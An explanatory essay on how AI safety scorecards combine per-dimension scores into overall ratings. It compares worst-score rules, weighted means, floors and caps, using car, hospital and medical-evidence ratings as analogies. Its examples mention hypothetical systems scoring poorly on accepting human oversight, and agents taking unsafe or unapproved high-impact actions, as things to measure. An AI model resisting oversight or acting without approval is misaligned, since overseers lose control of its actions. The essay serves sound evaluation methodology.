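GRADE, a system medical guideline panels use to rate the certainty of evidence, applies the worst-component rule only to the most important outcomes. A panel scores each outcome of a treatment from 1 to 9 for importance and calls those scoring 7 to 9 critical. It then rates the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. In general, the overall certainty is the lowest rating among the critical outcomes.

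Suppose the evidence about a drug is high-certainty for deaths, low for strokes and very low for mild nausea. If deaths and strokes are critical but nausea isn't, the overall certainty is low, because the panel must weigh the drug's effects on deaths and strokes together to make a recommendation, and it can't do so confidently while the stroke figure is so uncertain. Nausea doesn't lower the rating because it is unlikely to change the decision.

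The filter is also useful for safety scores, even though they rate how badly a system behaves and GRADE rates how much is known. A scorecard publisher could apply the worst-component rule only to dimensions where failure can cause severe harm, and report the others separately. The publisher should choose these critical dimensions before testing, as with the full list.

### False alarms and the lowest of ten scores

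The worst-component rule has a statistical problem that gets worse as the scorecard gets longer. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a system that is safe on that dimension. If a system is safe on all ten dimensions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Four in ten safe systems would therefore get a failing overall rating.

Scores have the same problem. Suppose a system's true score is 75 on all ten dimensions, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value, so the expected overall score is 75 − 1.54 × 5, or about 67. The overall score is biased downward even though each test is unbiased, because the lowest score is usually one that error has reduced.

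| Number of dimensions | Chance of at least one false alarm | Expected lowest score when every true score is 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 75.0 |
| 5 | 23% | 69.2 |
| 10 | 40% | 67.3 |
| 20 | 64% | 65.7 |

With ten dimensions, this system has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring at least 75 on every test and being rated Green. To have a 95% chance of Green, a system would need a true score of about 88 on every dimension. The Green threshold is therefore much stricter for the overall rating than for any single row, even though the card shows the same number for both.

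The bias is largest when a system's scores are close together, so the rule exaggerates the weakness of a system with even scores, like N, more than that of one with a single very low score, like M. If N's scores in the table are its true ones, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 5, the lowest score in a fresh run of all six tests would average about 67 instead of 70. M's 40 is so far below its other known scores that errors in those scores would almost never make one of them the lowest.

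Errors on a real scorecard are rarely independent. If one automated evaluator judges all the tests and is too harsh, it lowers every score. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the expected lowest of the ten scores is about 70 instead of 67, and the same systems tend to get false alarms on several tests. But all the scores may then be too high or too low together, and taking the lowest doesn't correct that.

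Retesting the worst result reduces false alarms. If a dimension fails only when two independent tests both fail, its false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm across ten dimensions drops from 40% to about 2.5%. But requiring two failures also misses more real problems. A test that detects a real failure 90% of the time detects it twice in a row only 81% of the time. A larger or better second test is preferable to repeating the first, especially where a missed failure could be catastrophic.

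When retesting a numerical score, the publisher should use the new score alone, because averaging it with the old one keeps part of the bad luck that led to the retest. The publisher also needs to retest every score close to the lowest. In the example with ten true scores of 75, the second-lowest score averages about 70, so if only the lowest were replaced, the overall score would still average no more than about 70. The publisher should also fix the number of retests in advance and publish all the results, or a developer could keep testing until it passed.

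Using a margin, so that the publisher lowers a grade only when a score is clearly below the threshold, takes fewer resources. But to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% across ten dimensions with true scores of 75, the publisher would have to move the Green boundary from 75 to about 62. A system with a true score of 65 on one dimension would then be rated Green on that dimension about 70% of the time. The margin therefore reduces false alarms for safe systems, but it also gives Green to some systems that belong in Amber. This suits a public ranking better than a release decision, where a publisher might put the margin on the other side of the threshold and treat a system as dangerous until the evidence rules it out.

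Larger tests reduce the error without changing the threshold. If the error comes only from the choice of prompts, using four times as many independent prompts halves it, and the expected lowest score rises from about 67 to 71. More prompts would not correct the errors of an evaluator that misjudges the answers.

### Changes the overall rating does not show

If the developer of M raises M's cyber score from 85 to 99, the overall rating stays the same, because human oversight is still M's lowest score. This gives the developer a reason to improve human oversight first, which is probably what a buyer wants. But a developer that cannot quickly improve its system's lowest score gets no credit for making the system safer in other ways.

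The rating can even improve as a system gets worse. Suppose M's score for human oversight rises from 40 to 45, while its other four known scores each drop by 35 to 50 points, to 45. The overall score then rises by 5 points, unless the missing manipulation score is below 45. This example is extreme, but the trade-offs between dimensions that the AI Index describes could easily produce smaller versions of it.

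Taking the worst component also treats several moderate problems the same as one. A system with 70 on all six dimensions gets the same overall score as N, which has 70 on only one. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 framework that its risk categories were likely to interact. A model with moderate hacking skills and a moderate ability to act alone might be more dangerous than either rating suggests, because it could carry out attacks without waiting for instructions. Taking the higher of the two ratings leaves out any added danger from the combination.

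Reporting the second-worst score next to the worst helps with some of this. M would appear as "40, next 80" and N as "70, next 75", so a reader could see that M has one severe weakness and N has several scores close together. (M's 80 is provisional until someone tests M for manipulation.) The second score can also break ties between systems with the same worst score. For grades, a count of the components with the worst grade may be more useful. In the MLCommons draft, "High risk on seven of seven hazards" would have separated the three worst systems from the other two in their group.

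Adding a dimension can lower the overall rating or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. MLCommons' draft had no tests for six of its 13 hazards, and testing them could not have raised any overall grade. A system with a worst score of 70 on six dimensions has not necessarily done worse than one with a worst score of 72 on three, because the second system had fewer chances to fail. When a publisher adds a dimension, it should report the rating under both the old and new lists for one edition, so that readers can tell whether a lower grade comes from the system or from the extra test.

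## Weighted averages and what they hide

An average uses every score, so adding a dimension can raise the overall rating as well as lower it. The usual kind is the weighted arithmetic mean. If a system's scores are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and the publisher gives them weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, then

arithmetic mean = (*w*₁ × *s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ × *s*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them. When the weights add up to 1,

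geometric mean = *s*₁^*w*₁ × *s*₂^*w*₂ × … × *s*ₙ^*w*ₙ

where ^ means "to the power of". For five scores with equal weights, this is the fifth root of their product.

The table applies both to Systems M and N, with equal weights and whatever results each system has (five for M, six for N).

| Rule | System M | System N |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 78.0 (Green) | 74.2 (Amber) |
| Geometric mean | 74.7 (Amber) | 74.1 (Amber) |
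| Worst component | 40 (Red) | 70 (Amber) |

The arithmetic mean makes M Green even though M scored 40 for acceptance of human oversight, while N, which has no Red results, is Amber. The extra manipulation result hardly affects N, since both of N's means are 74.0 without it.

### A weight is an exchange rate

The OECD handbook points out that a weight in either an arithmetic or a geometric mean expresses a trade-off between dimensions. Most people instead read it as a measure of how important a dimension is. In an arithmetic mean, the weights determine how many points gained on one dimension make up for a point lost on another, which is known as compensation. If human oversight has a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 1, a system that loses one point on oversight can recover its overall score by gaining three on privacy.

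With equal weights, a one-point lead on any dimension offsets a one-point deficit on any other. M trails N by 30 points on oversight, but leads by 10 on cyber misuse, 15 on biological and chemical misuse, 20 on harmful-content refusal and 5 on privacy. Its leads total 50 points. Subtracting the 30-point deficit leaves 20, and dividing by five dimensions gives M's 4-point lead in the average. Anyone who thinks M should not rank above N is objecting to this one-for-one trade between dimensions.

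The exchange rate also depends on the scale. If a publisher stretches the privacy scores to cover twice the range, each original point of privacy counts double, although the printed weight is the same. If every system scores between 92 and 94 on a dimension with a weight of 20%, that dimension can change the gap between two systems by at most 0.4 points, so it will rarely affect the ranking, however important it is. Printed weights are therefore a poor guide to which dimensions affect a ranking most, unless the publisher also reports how widely the scores vary.

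The OECD handbook says that weights can keep their ordinary meaning of importance only if the rule for combining scores doesn't let high scores compensate for low ones. One such rule compares systems in pairs and adds up the weights of the dimensions on which each does better. M beats N on four of the five shared dimensions, so with equal weights it wins by 80% to 20%. N would win only if oversight had more than half the weight. The rule keeps M's large leads from offsetting its deficit in oversight, but it also ignores the size of that deficit, so the result would be the same if M had scored 0 for oversight. The rule therefore offers little protection against a single dangerous result, though it is a reasonable way to rank countries.

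### How the geometric mean treats low scores

Suppose one system scores 50 and 50 on two dimensions, and another scores 90 and 10. Both have an arithmetic mean of 50, but their geometric means are 50 and 30. The geometric mean penalizes uneven scores, so M drops from 78 to 74.7 while N's score barely changes.

The geometric mean also gives developers more reason to work on their weakest dimension. Raising M's oversight score from 40 to 41 adds about 0.37 to its geometric mean, while raising its refusal score from 95 to 96 adds about 0.16. Either change adds 0.2 to the arithmetic mean. The OECD handbook observes that countries with low scores prefer arithmetic means for this reason, and AI developers with one bad result presumably would too.

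The penalty is still fairly mild at M's level. On the five shared dimensions, M's oversight score would have to fall to 38 before N overtook it, compared with below 20 under the arithmetic mean. But the penalty becomes extreme close to zero. A system that scores 100 on four dimensions and 1 on the fifth has a geometric mean of about 40, and if the 1 becomes a 0, the mean is 0. Few safety tests are precise enough to justify a 40-point drop in the overall rating for a one-point difference on one dimension.

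A zero can also be an artifact of the scale. Min-max scaling gives the lowest scorer on each dimension a 0. If M and N are the only systems in the group, N gets a 0 on four of the shared dimensions and M gets a 0 on oversight, so both have a geometric mean of 0. A publisher using the geometric mean needs a scale on which 0 has a definite meaning, such as failing every item in the test.

### The masking proposition

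*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that, whichever dimension is critical and however large its weight, one possible system can have a higher weighted arithmetic mean than another but a lower score on that dimension. The result holds when there are at least two dimensions, scores run from 0 to 1, and the weights are all positive and add up to 1.

The proof is by construction. Suppose A scores 0 on the critical dimension, which has weight *w*, and 1 on all the others, so its weighted mean is 1 − *w*. Suppose B scores *b* on every dimension, so its mean is *b*. Because the other dimensions have some weight, 1 − *w* is greater than 0, and we can choose a *b* between 0 and 1 − *w*. A then has the higher mean, although B scores higher on the critical dimension.

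If the critical dimension has 20% of the weight, a system that scores 0 on it and 100 on everything else gets 80 overall, which ranks it above a system that scores 79 on everything. The paper calls this compensatory masking.

The proposition shows that masking is possible, not that it is common. A heavier weight on the critical dimension limits how much can be masked. System A can lead B by at most 100 points on each of the other dimensions, so the average can hide only a deficit smaller than 100 × (1 − *w*)/*w* points on the critical one. At a weight of 90%, that is about 11 points. At 50% or less, the average can hide a deficit of almost any size. Only one dimension can have more than half the weight, so if a scorecard has two critical dimensions, heavy weighting cannot protect both.

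Switching to the geometric mean does not remove the problem either. The proof's system A would get a geometric mean of 0, but a system with 40 on the critical dimension and 100 on the other four would get 83.3, which is higher than the score of a system with 80 on all five.

A more everyday example, from the paper's own subject, is software that reads invoices, which can misread 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 or get one letter of a description wrong. The paper gives each field a severity weight so that misreading the amount counts for more, but notes that many correct low-risk fields can still dilute one critical error. If an invoice has one critical field with a weight of 10 and 90 minor fields with a weight of 1 each, a system that gets only the critical field wrong has a weighted error of 10%. It would score 90% even though its error could lead someone to pay ten times the amount owed. The paper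 keeps the weighted error for ranking and monitoring, and requires a separate error rate for critical fields to be reported next to it.

### An AILuminate grade of Good with a Poor inside it

AILuminate v1.0 has the same weakness, because its overall grade pools the responses to all its prompts. Each of the 12 hazards has 1,000 prompts, so the pooled rate of unsafe responses is the equally weighted mean of the 12 hazard rates. Ghosh and colleagues use a separate reference score for each hazard, but for simplicity, the following example uses a reference of 1% for every hazard and overall. It considers an invented system that does well on eleven hazards and badly on the twelfth.

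| Prompts | Unsafe responses | Rate | Ratio to reference | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of eleven hazards | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.2 | Very Good |
| Twelfth hazard | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 10 | Poor |
| All hazards pooled | 122 of 12,000 | 1.02% | 1.02 | Good |

If the twelfth hazard is indiscriminate weapons, the system is rated Good overall even though it gives an unsafe answer to one in ten prompts about them. The overall grade would drop to Fair only if the twelfth hazard had more than 157 unsafe responses, or 15.7%.

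Another system could also have 122 unsafe responses, but with ten or eleven on each hazard. It would get the same overall score, with a Good on all 12 hazards. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that a report has to preserve the detail that later claims will need, because an aggregate can make quite different results indistinguishable. A buyer worried about weapons therefore needs the weapons grade as well as the overall one.

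Using the geometric mean would barely change this result. The system gives safe responses 99.8% of the time on eleven hazards and 90% of the time on the twelfth, so its arithmetic mean is 98.98% and its geometric mean is 98.94%. The geometric mean is sensitive to the ratios between scores, and 90 is only about 10% lower than 99.8, even though the unsafe rate is 50 times as high. When all the scores are near the top of the scale, a geometric mean is unlikely to expose a bad one.

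### How two company ratings are averaged

The AI Safety Index averages letter grades in two stages. The Future of Life Institute assigns reviewers to domains that match their expertise. It converts their grades to numbers on the US GPA scale (4.0 for an A, 3.3 for a B+, 0 for an F) and averages them to get a score for each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts for one sixth.

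In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.67, which is a C+. But it got only a D for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling future systems at least as capable as humans. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic's overall score was almost the same, although its grade had changed in every domain.

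| Domain | Anthropic, December 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ |
| Current harms | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B- | B |
| Information sharing | A- | B+ |
| Overall | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |

Some of these changes may come from the rating process. The Future of Life Institute used eight reviewers in December and seven in July, and it added two indicators on current harms. But someone who compared only the overall grades would miss these changes. OpenAI's score also moved little, from 2.31 to 2.28, but that lowered its grade from C+ to C.

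If the July index used the lowest domain grade instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would each get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. This would draw attention to existential safety, which is the lowest grade, or tied for lowest, for all nine companies. But the ranking would lose a lot of information, since Meta, with an average of 1.32, would get the same F as Mistral, with 0.33.

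Reviewers choose their own weights within each domain, which makes good use of their expert judgement. But the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate a domain score with different weights. The institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistent grading.

SaferAI, the nonprofit that rates written safety frameworks on 65 criteria, publishes its weights. Its researchers give each criterion one of seven scores from 0% to 100%, then take weighted averages in several stages. The last stage combines four areas, each weighted 25%: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

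Because the averages are nested, a criterion's final weight is the product of the weights at each stage. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) lists the weights for one area as of July 2025. A criterion on covering the risks known from the literature made up 50% of its sub-area, the sub-area made up 40% of risk identification, and risk identification made up 25% of the total. The criterion's final weight was therefore 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 5%. A criterion on the expertise of outside testers was nested one stage deeper and had a final weight of about 0.5%. The weights printed next to the two criteria were 50% and 33%, so few readers would guess that the first counted about ten times as much as the second.

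For some criteria, SaferAI takes the higher of two scores instead of averaging them. A company that doesn't commit to rigorous evaluations of its own can still get full marks if it commits to having outsiders do them. Letting one score fully make up for the other is sensible here because either route achieves the same goal. It would be much harder to defend if the two scores were for privacy and biological misuse.

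Anthropic had the highest overall score in SaferAI's ranking. OpenAI scored one point lower overall but higher in two of the four areas. SaferAI has since updated the ranking.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% |

Anthropic leads because of its governance score. If governance had less than about 19% of the weight instead of 25%, and the other categories shared the rest equally, OpenAI would be first. Under any weights, both companies are far ahead of Cohere, which came last with 8%, so the bottom of this ranking is much more reliable than the top. Anyone can check this because SaferAI publishes its scores and weights.

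### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the usual default, and nobody can accuse a publisher who uses them of adjusting the weights to favour a particular system. But they are not neutral, because they make a point on privacy count as much as a point on human oversight in M's five tested dimensions, which few people would defend. Their effect also depends on how the publisher divides up the dimensions.

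Expert weights address this by relying on people who know the risks. The OECD handbook describes a budget allocation method in which each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the indicators, giving more to those that should count for more. The handbook says that this works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because a longer list puts the experts under serious mental strain. The method could just handle AILuminate's 12 hazards but not a list of 65 criteria, which is a good reason to use nested weights like SaferAI's for longer lists.

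The question experts are asked also matters. If they are asked how important privacy is, they will probably give a number that expresses importance, but the formula will use it as an exchange rate between criteria. It would be better to ask how many points of privacy they would give up for one point of human oversight. SaferAI is open to this objection because it sets its weights by how important it thinks each criterion is for managing risk. Opinion polls have the same problem, though they are cheap and can show what the public cares about.

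Statistical methods such as principal components analysis and factor analysis derive the weights from the scores themselves, by grouping indicators that rise and fall together. They cannot produce weights when the indicators are uncorrelated, and a correlation is not evidence about harm. In the OECD handbook's example, an index of business readiness for the internet, the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website had a correlation of 0.88. Whether to reduce their weights depended on whether they measured different things, and the correlation alone could not show that. Similarly, scores for two kinds of misuse might be closely correlated across AI models, and both kinds might still deserve full weight because each could kill people.

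Another statistical method, "benefit of the doubt", uses the data to set separate weights for each country, usually the weights that give that country its highest score. This can be fair when countries have legitimately different priorities, but it would be a bad way to rate safety. M's score could be based entirely on harmful-content refusal, where it beats N, and N's entirely on oversight, so both would get the top rating.

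### Testing the weights

No method produces weights that everyone has to accept, so a publisher should find out how much the result depends on them. For two systems, the simplest test is to look for the point where the ranking changes. Let oversight have weight *w*, and let the other four dimensions share the rest equally. M averages 87.5 on those four and N averages 75, so the scores are equal when

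40*w* + 87.5(1 − *w*) = 70*w* + 75(1 − *w*)

This gives *w* = 12.5/42.5, or about 29%. N ranks first whenever oversight has more weight than that. The equal share is 20%, so raising the weight on oversight by half, to 30%, is enough to put N ahead. At the 29% threshold, one point of oversight counts as much as 1.67 points on any other dimension. Valuing oversight more than that is not extreme for a company that wants to run an agent unattended, so a publisher who ranks M first should state the threshold next to the ranking.

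With the geometric mean, the ranking changes when oversight has about 21% of the weight, so M's lead under equal weights is very fragile.

A broader test uses many sets of weights. The OECD handbook describes a simulation that draws each weight at random between 0 and 1, scales the weights to add up to 1, and repeats this 10,000 times. The handbook uses it to see how strongly a composite correlates with another variable, but the same draws can test a ranking. On the five shared dimensions, M has the higher arithmetic mean in about 79% of draws, but the higher geometric mean in only about 54%.

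The 79% is the share of random weightings that put M first, not the probability that M is safer. Some of those weightings are ones nobody would defend, such as putting nearly all the weight on privacy, and they count as much as sensible ones. It would be more useful to collect weights from several experts or groups of users and report how many of these sets put M first. If the rankings differ, the publisher could print both and explain why they differ.

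The handbook recommends varying the normalization method, the aggregation rule and the list of indicators as well as the weights, and then working out which choice has the most effect. For M and N, the aggregation rule has the most effect, because the worst-component rule puts N ahead whatever the weights.

### What averages do well

An average rises when any one score improves and the others stay the same. If M's developer raises its cyber score from 85 to 99, the arithmetic mean rises from 78 to 80.8. The average also reflects declines in scores other than the worst. In the earlier example where all five of M's scores end up at 45, the worst score improves, but the average drops from 78 to 45. An average can also distinguish systems with the same worst score. A system that scores 70 on all six dimensions has the same worst score as N, but it averages 70 and N averages 74.2.

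An average is also less sensitive than the lowest score to a single noisy test. If one of ten equally weighted scores is 10 points too low, the average falls by 1 point, whereas the lowest score could fall by as much as 10. In the earlier example of ten true scores of 75, random error pulled the lowest measured score down to about 67 on average. The arithmetic mean of the same ten scores is still 75 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 5 for each score. This advantage is smaller when the tests share a source of error, such as one automated evaluator. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the mean is 3.7, and adding more dimensions would reduce it only slightly.

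These are good reasons to use an average for ranking systems or tracking progress, but weaker reasons to use one for a release decision, because a developer can raise an average by working on whatever is easiest to improve. M's developer could raise the other four scores to 100 and reach an average of 88, well within the Green range, with human oversight still at 40.

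## Adding floors and caps to an average

A publisher can keep the average and still stop M from getting a Green rating. Suppose Green requires an average of at least 75 and a score of at least 50 on every dimension. M's average of 78 is high enough, but its 40 for human oversight is too low, so M drops to Amber. Raising its other four scores to 100 would not make it Green. N scores at least 50 on every dimension, but its average of 74.2 is just below 75, so N is Amber too.

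### Four ways to limit an average

With a floor, the publisher checks each dimension against a minimum before looking at the average. A system that falls below any minimum cannot get the rating, however good its average. The publisher can then rank the systems that passed by their averages, so N would appear in the ranking and M would not.

With a cap, the publisher calculates the average first and then lowers the rating if the system scored badly on one dimension. The rule "No Green with a score below 50" can be described as either a floor for Green or a cap at Amber. A publisher could choose a stricter cap, such as Red for any system that scores below 50 on any dimension.

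A deduction lowers the rating by a fixed amount, whatever the starting rating. If a score below 50 lowers the rating by one colour, M goes from Green to Amber. A system with an average of 60 and a score of 40 on one dimension goes from Amber to Red, whereas a cap at Amber would leave it at Amber.

A counting rule lets several moderate weaknesses lower the rating as much as one severe weakness. If three Ambers count as a Red, a system that scores 70 on all six dimensions is rated Red overall, although its average and lowest score are both Amber.

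The table applies these rules to the colour that each system's average would give it, using M's five tested dimensions.

| Rule | System M | System N | 70 on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alone | Green | Amber | Amber |
| Green needs at least 50 on every dimension | Amber | Amber | Amber |
| A score below 50 caps the rating at Red | Red | Amber | Amber |
| A score below 50 costs one colour | Amber | Amber | Amber |
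| One Red or three Ambers makes the rating Red | Red | Amber | Red |

The mildest of these rules gives M and N the same colour, which may be too generous to M. A publisher who adds a floor for Green should therefore also set one for Amber.

### Euro NCAP's floors for each star

Euro NCAP, which tests the safety of new cars sold in Europe, sets a separate floor for each star rating. Its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) gives a car up to 100 points in each of four stages: Safe Driving, Crash Avoidance, Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety. Five stars require at least 80 points in every stage, four stars 70, three stars 60, two stars 50 and one star 40. If M and N were cars and their dimensions were stages, N would get four stars because its lowest score is 70, and M could get at most one.

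The protocol also has weights (50% for Crash Protection, 20% each for Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance, and 10% for Post-Crash Safety), but they don't affect the stars. Euro NCAP uses them only to rank cars for its annual Best in Class awards.

Euro NCAP temporarily lowered some floors to give manufacturers time to adapt. In 2026 a five-star car needs 60 for Safe Driving and 70 for Crash Avoidance. The floors rise to 70 and 80 in 2027, and both are 80 from 2028. Five stars in 2026 will therefore require lower scores in these two areas than five stars in 2028, and a buyer comparing used cars would need to know the year of the test.

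Under the protocol, a car that misses a floor in one stage can make up as many as 5 points with a surplus from an adjacent stage. This applies only among the first three stages, and each surplus point can be used only once. A car with 77 for Crash Protection and 83 for Crash Avoidance can still get five stars. Euro NCAP says that it added this rule mainly to make the rating more stable mathematically, and that technologies in adjacent stages can partly address the same crashes. An AI publisher would need a similar reason to let two dimensions share points. For example, strong monitoring by human operators might prevent some of the harm from weak refusals, but good privacy would not help prevent a chemical attack.

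Euro NCAP adds limits, which it calls backstops, to the floors. A car that meets every floor for five stars gets only four if any of the listed body regions, such as the driver's head and neck, has a red result in a physical crash test. If a car misses the required score for carrying children safely, Euro NCAP deducts the shortfall from the car's Crash Protection score. A car also needs at least 10 of the 20 points for protecting pedestrians and cyclists in an impact before it can earn points for avoiding frontal collisions with them. Euro NCAP's reason for the last rule is that the two kinds of protection work better together. It says it introduced backstops because a rating calculated from many tests can have unintended consequences.

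Floors on totals can miss a weakness inside a total. According to Autotouring, a Luxembourg motoring magazine, the BMW iX3 got five stars under the 2026 rules with 73% for Safe Driving, 82% for Crash Avoidance, 86% for Crash Protection and 95% for Post-Crash Safety. The 86% includes only 64% for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, and within that only 17% for protecting the pelvis. The backstop for red results applies to pedestrians and cyclists only when every test point in a body region is red, which is probably why the car did not lose a star. Similarly, a floor on "misuse" would not reveal a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks but helps with nerve agents, so a publisher has to put the floor on the narrower dimension.

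### The safety limit on US hospital stars

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, also awards hospitals one to five stars. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026) describes a calculation that starts from a weighted average instead of floors. Mortality, safety of care, readmissions and patient experience each have 22% of the weight, and timely and effective care has 12%. An algorithm sorts the hospitals' averages into five clusters, which become the star ratings. CMS then caps a hospital's rating at four stars if the hospital is in the lowest quarter for safety and has results for at least three safety measures.

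CMS introduced the cap in 2026 because hospitals could get five stars despite being in the lowest quarter for safety. CMS reports that the cap lowered the ratings of 15 hospitals, or 0.5% of those rated, while 385 hospitals received five stars. The cap therefore affected about 4% of the hospitals that would otherwise have had five stars, and no others.

A deduction would affect many more hospitals than a cap. Under the rule that CMS (2025) announced in November 2025, a deduction is due to replace the cap in 2027, and every hospital in the lowest safety quarter with two stars or more will automatically lose one. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports the agency's estimates from 2024 data that the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals, and the deduction 459, or 16%. Both rules have the same trigger, so the difference comes entirely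 from how they change the rating. The details for 2027 could still change, since CMS's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026), a summary of a rule proposed in July, includes another proposal on how the stars should emphasize safety.

Two features of the hospital cap would be bad choices for AI. The trigger is relative, so a quarter of hospitals will always be in the lowest quarter, even if all of them become safe or all become dangerous. CMS also does not plan to mark capped hospitals on its public website or in the reports it sends to hospitals. A hospital can find out by checking whether its average falls in the five-star range, but a patient who sees four stars cannot easily tell a good all-round hospital from an otherwise excellent one with a poor safety record. On an AI scorecard, a label such as "Amber (human oversight)" would avoid this second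 problem.

### Counting moderate weaknesses

Cochrane, an international organization that reviews health research, uses a tool called RoB 2 to judge the risk that bias has distorted a result from a randomized trial. Reviewers rate five domains as low risk, some concerns or high risk: randomization, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. The overall rating is low only if all five domains are low, and one high-risk domain is enough to make it high. The overall rating can also be high if several domains are rated "some concerns" and together they substantially lower confidence in the result.

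So far this is the worst-component rule. But reviewers can also rate a result high risk when several domains raise some concerns and together substantially reduce confidence in it. RoB 2 sets no number for "several", which lets reviewers consider whether the problems compound each other, but also means that two reviewers can reach different overall ratings from the same five domain ratings. A publisher of ratings for competing AI developers would probably do better with a fixed number, because the developers will otherwise argue over every case.

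Giving an overall Red at a fixed number of Ambers is unreliable when many scores are close to a colour boundary. Suppose again that N's scores are its true scores, and that a fresh run of the six tests has independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. Each of N's five scores of 75 has a 50% chance of being rated Amber, and its 70 has an 84% chance. N would then get at least three Ambers, and so an overall Red, about 76% of the time, although none of its true scores is below 70. Splitting a dimension in two can also turn one Amber into two. A counting rule works better if it counts a moderate weakness only when the score is clearly below the Green boundary, and if the publisher merges dimensions that measure the same failure.

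### Overriding rules for AI agents

Raza and colleagues use caps on individual dimensions, which suits a framework that normally publishes no overall rating. Their bands run from 0 (unacceptable) through 1 (below expectations), 2 (adequate) and 3 (good) to 4 (excellent). Three results override the usual bands:

- If the unsafe-action rate is 0.20 or more, the Safety dimension goes to band 0, and the evaluators flag the system as unsuitable for deployment under the conditions they tested.
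- If confirmation-gating is below 0.80, the Oversight dimension can be no higher than band 1. This measures whether an agent gets explicit approval before taking high-impact or irreversible actions.
- If contamination, meaning overlap between the test and the model's training data, is 0.40 or more, the evaluators withdraw the benchmark's score and may not use it to calculate any band.

The first two overrides create large jumps. On the framework's ordinary scale for rates where higher is better, 0.80 is excellent and 0.79 is good. With the override, an agent at 0.80 can still have an excellent Oversight band, but at 0.79 the band can be no higher than below expectations. If evaluators tested 100 high-impact actions, one missed confirmation could cause that drop.

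The form of the rules is more useful than the numbers, and the unsafe-action threshold seems too lenient. On the ordinary scale for rates where lower is better, anything from 0.10 to just under 0.20 is adequate. An agent that broke a safety constraint in 19% of its actions could therefore be rated adequate on that measure and avoid the override. That might be tolerable for an agent that sorts photographs, but hardly for one with access to a company's servers. Raza and colleagues describe their bands as defaults that can change between versions, and they list calibrating the thresholds to particular uses as future work.

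### Scores close to a floor

A floor of 50 fails a system that scores 49 and passes one that scores 51, even when the test is too imprecise to distinguish them reliably. Suppose a system's true score is 52 and the measured score again has a standard deviation of 5. The floor is 0.4 standard deviations below the true score, so the system fails about 34% of the time. A system with a true score of 48 would pass about 34% of the time.

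The publisher can add a margin in either direction or use a larger test. The table shows how often a system would pass under each option. The last column assumes the publisher planned four independent tests from the start and averaged their scores, which halves the standard deviation.

| True score | One test, at least 50 | One test, at least 42 | One test, at least 58 | Mean of four tests, at least 50 |
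|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 34% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 48 | 34% | 88% | 2% | 21% |
| 52 | 66% | 98% | 12% | 79% |
| 60 | 98% | over 99.9% | 66% | over 99.9% |

The lenient margin nearly always passes the system at 52, but it also passes a system as weak as M about a third of the time. The strict margin fails almost every system below 50, but it also fails a third of systems with a true score of 60. Four tests reduce both kinds of error, though a system at 48 still has a one in five chance of passing.

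Strict margins also need enough data. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* passes a system only if its average reaches a minimum and the upper confidence bound on every critical error rate is below a limit set before testing. Even a test with no errors leaves some doubt. After *n* independent trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is

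1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a system makes no errors in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 2,995 trials without an error. If a scorecard has ten such limits and the publisher wants 95% confidence that all of them hold, splitting the permitted 5% chance of a wrong conclusion equally among them raises the requirement to about 5,300 error-free trials for each. Prompts written from the same template are not fully independent, so a test that uses them would need more trials.

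Retesting helps only if it applies to passes as well as failures. If developers may retest failures but nobody retests passes, a system with a true score of 48 gets two chances, and its probability of passing rises from 34% to 57%. A publisher should retest scores on both sides of the floor, for example everything from 45 to 55. Under a similar proposal by Raza and colleagues, independent evaluators would rerun 2% of submissions, covering every organization at least once per cycle and otherwise favouring scores near an override. But with so small a sample, most scores near a threshold could still go unchecked.

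Borrowed points also soften the threshold. If a system could always borrow 5 points from an adjacent dimension, as a car sometimes can, the system at 52 would fail only 8% of the time. But the system at 48 would pass 73% of the time, so the rule mostly lowers the floor.

A graded deduction avoids the jump. The publisher might take half a point off the average for every point a dimension scores below 50. M would lose 5 points and score 73, while a system at 49 would lose only half a point. But high scores could then compensate for a low one again. If M's developer raised the other four scores to 100, M would score 88 − 5, or 83, and be Green again with its oversight score still at 40.

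A sliding cap is better on this point:

overall score = min(average, lowest score + 30)

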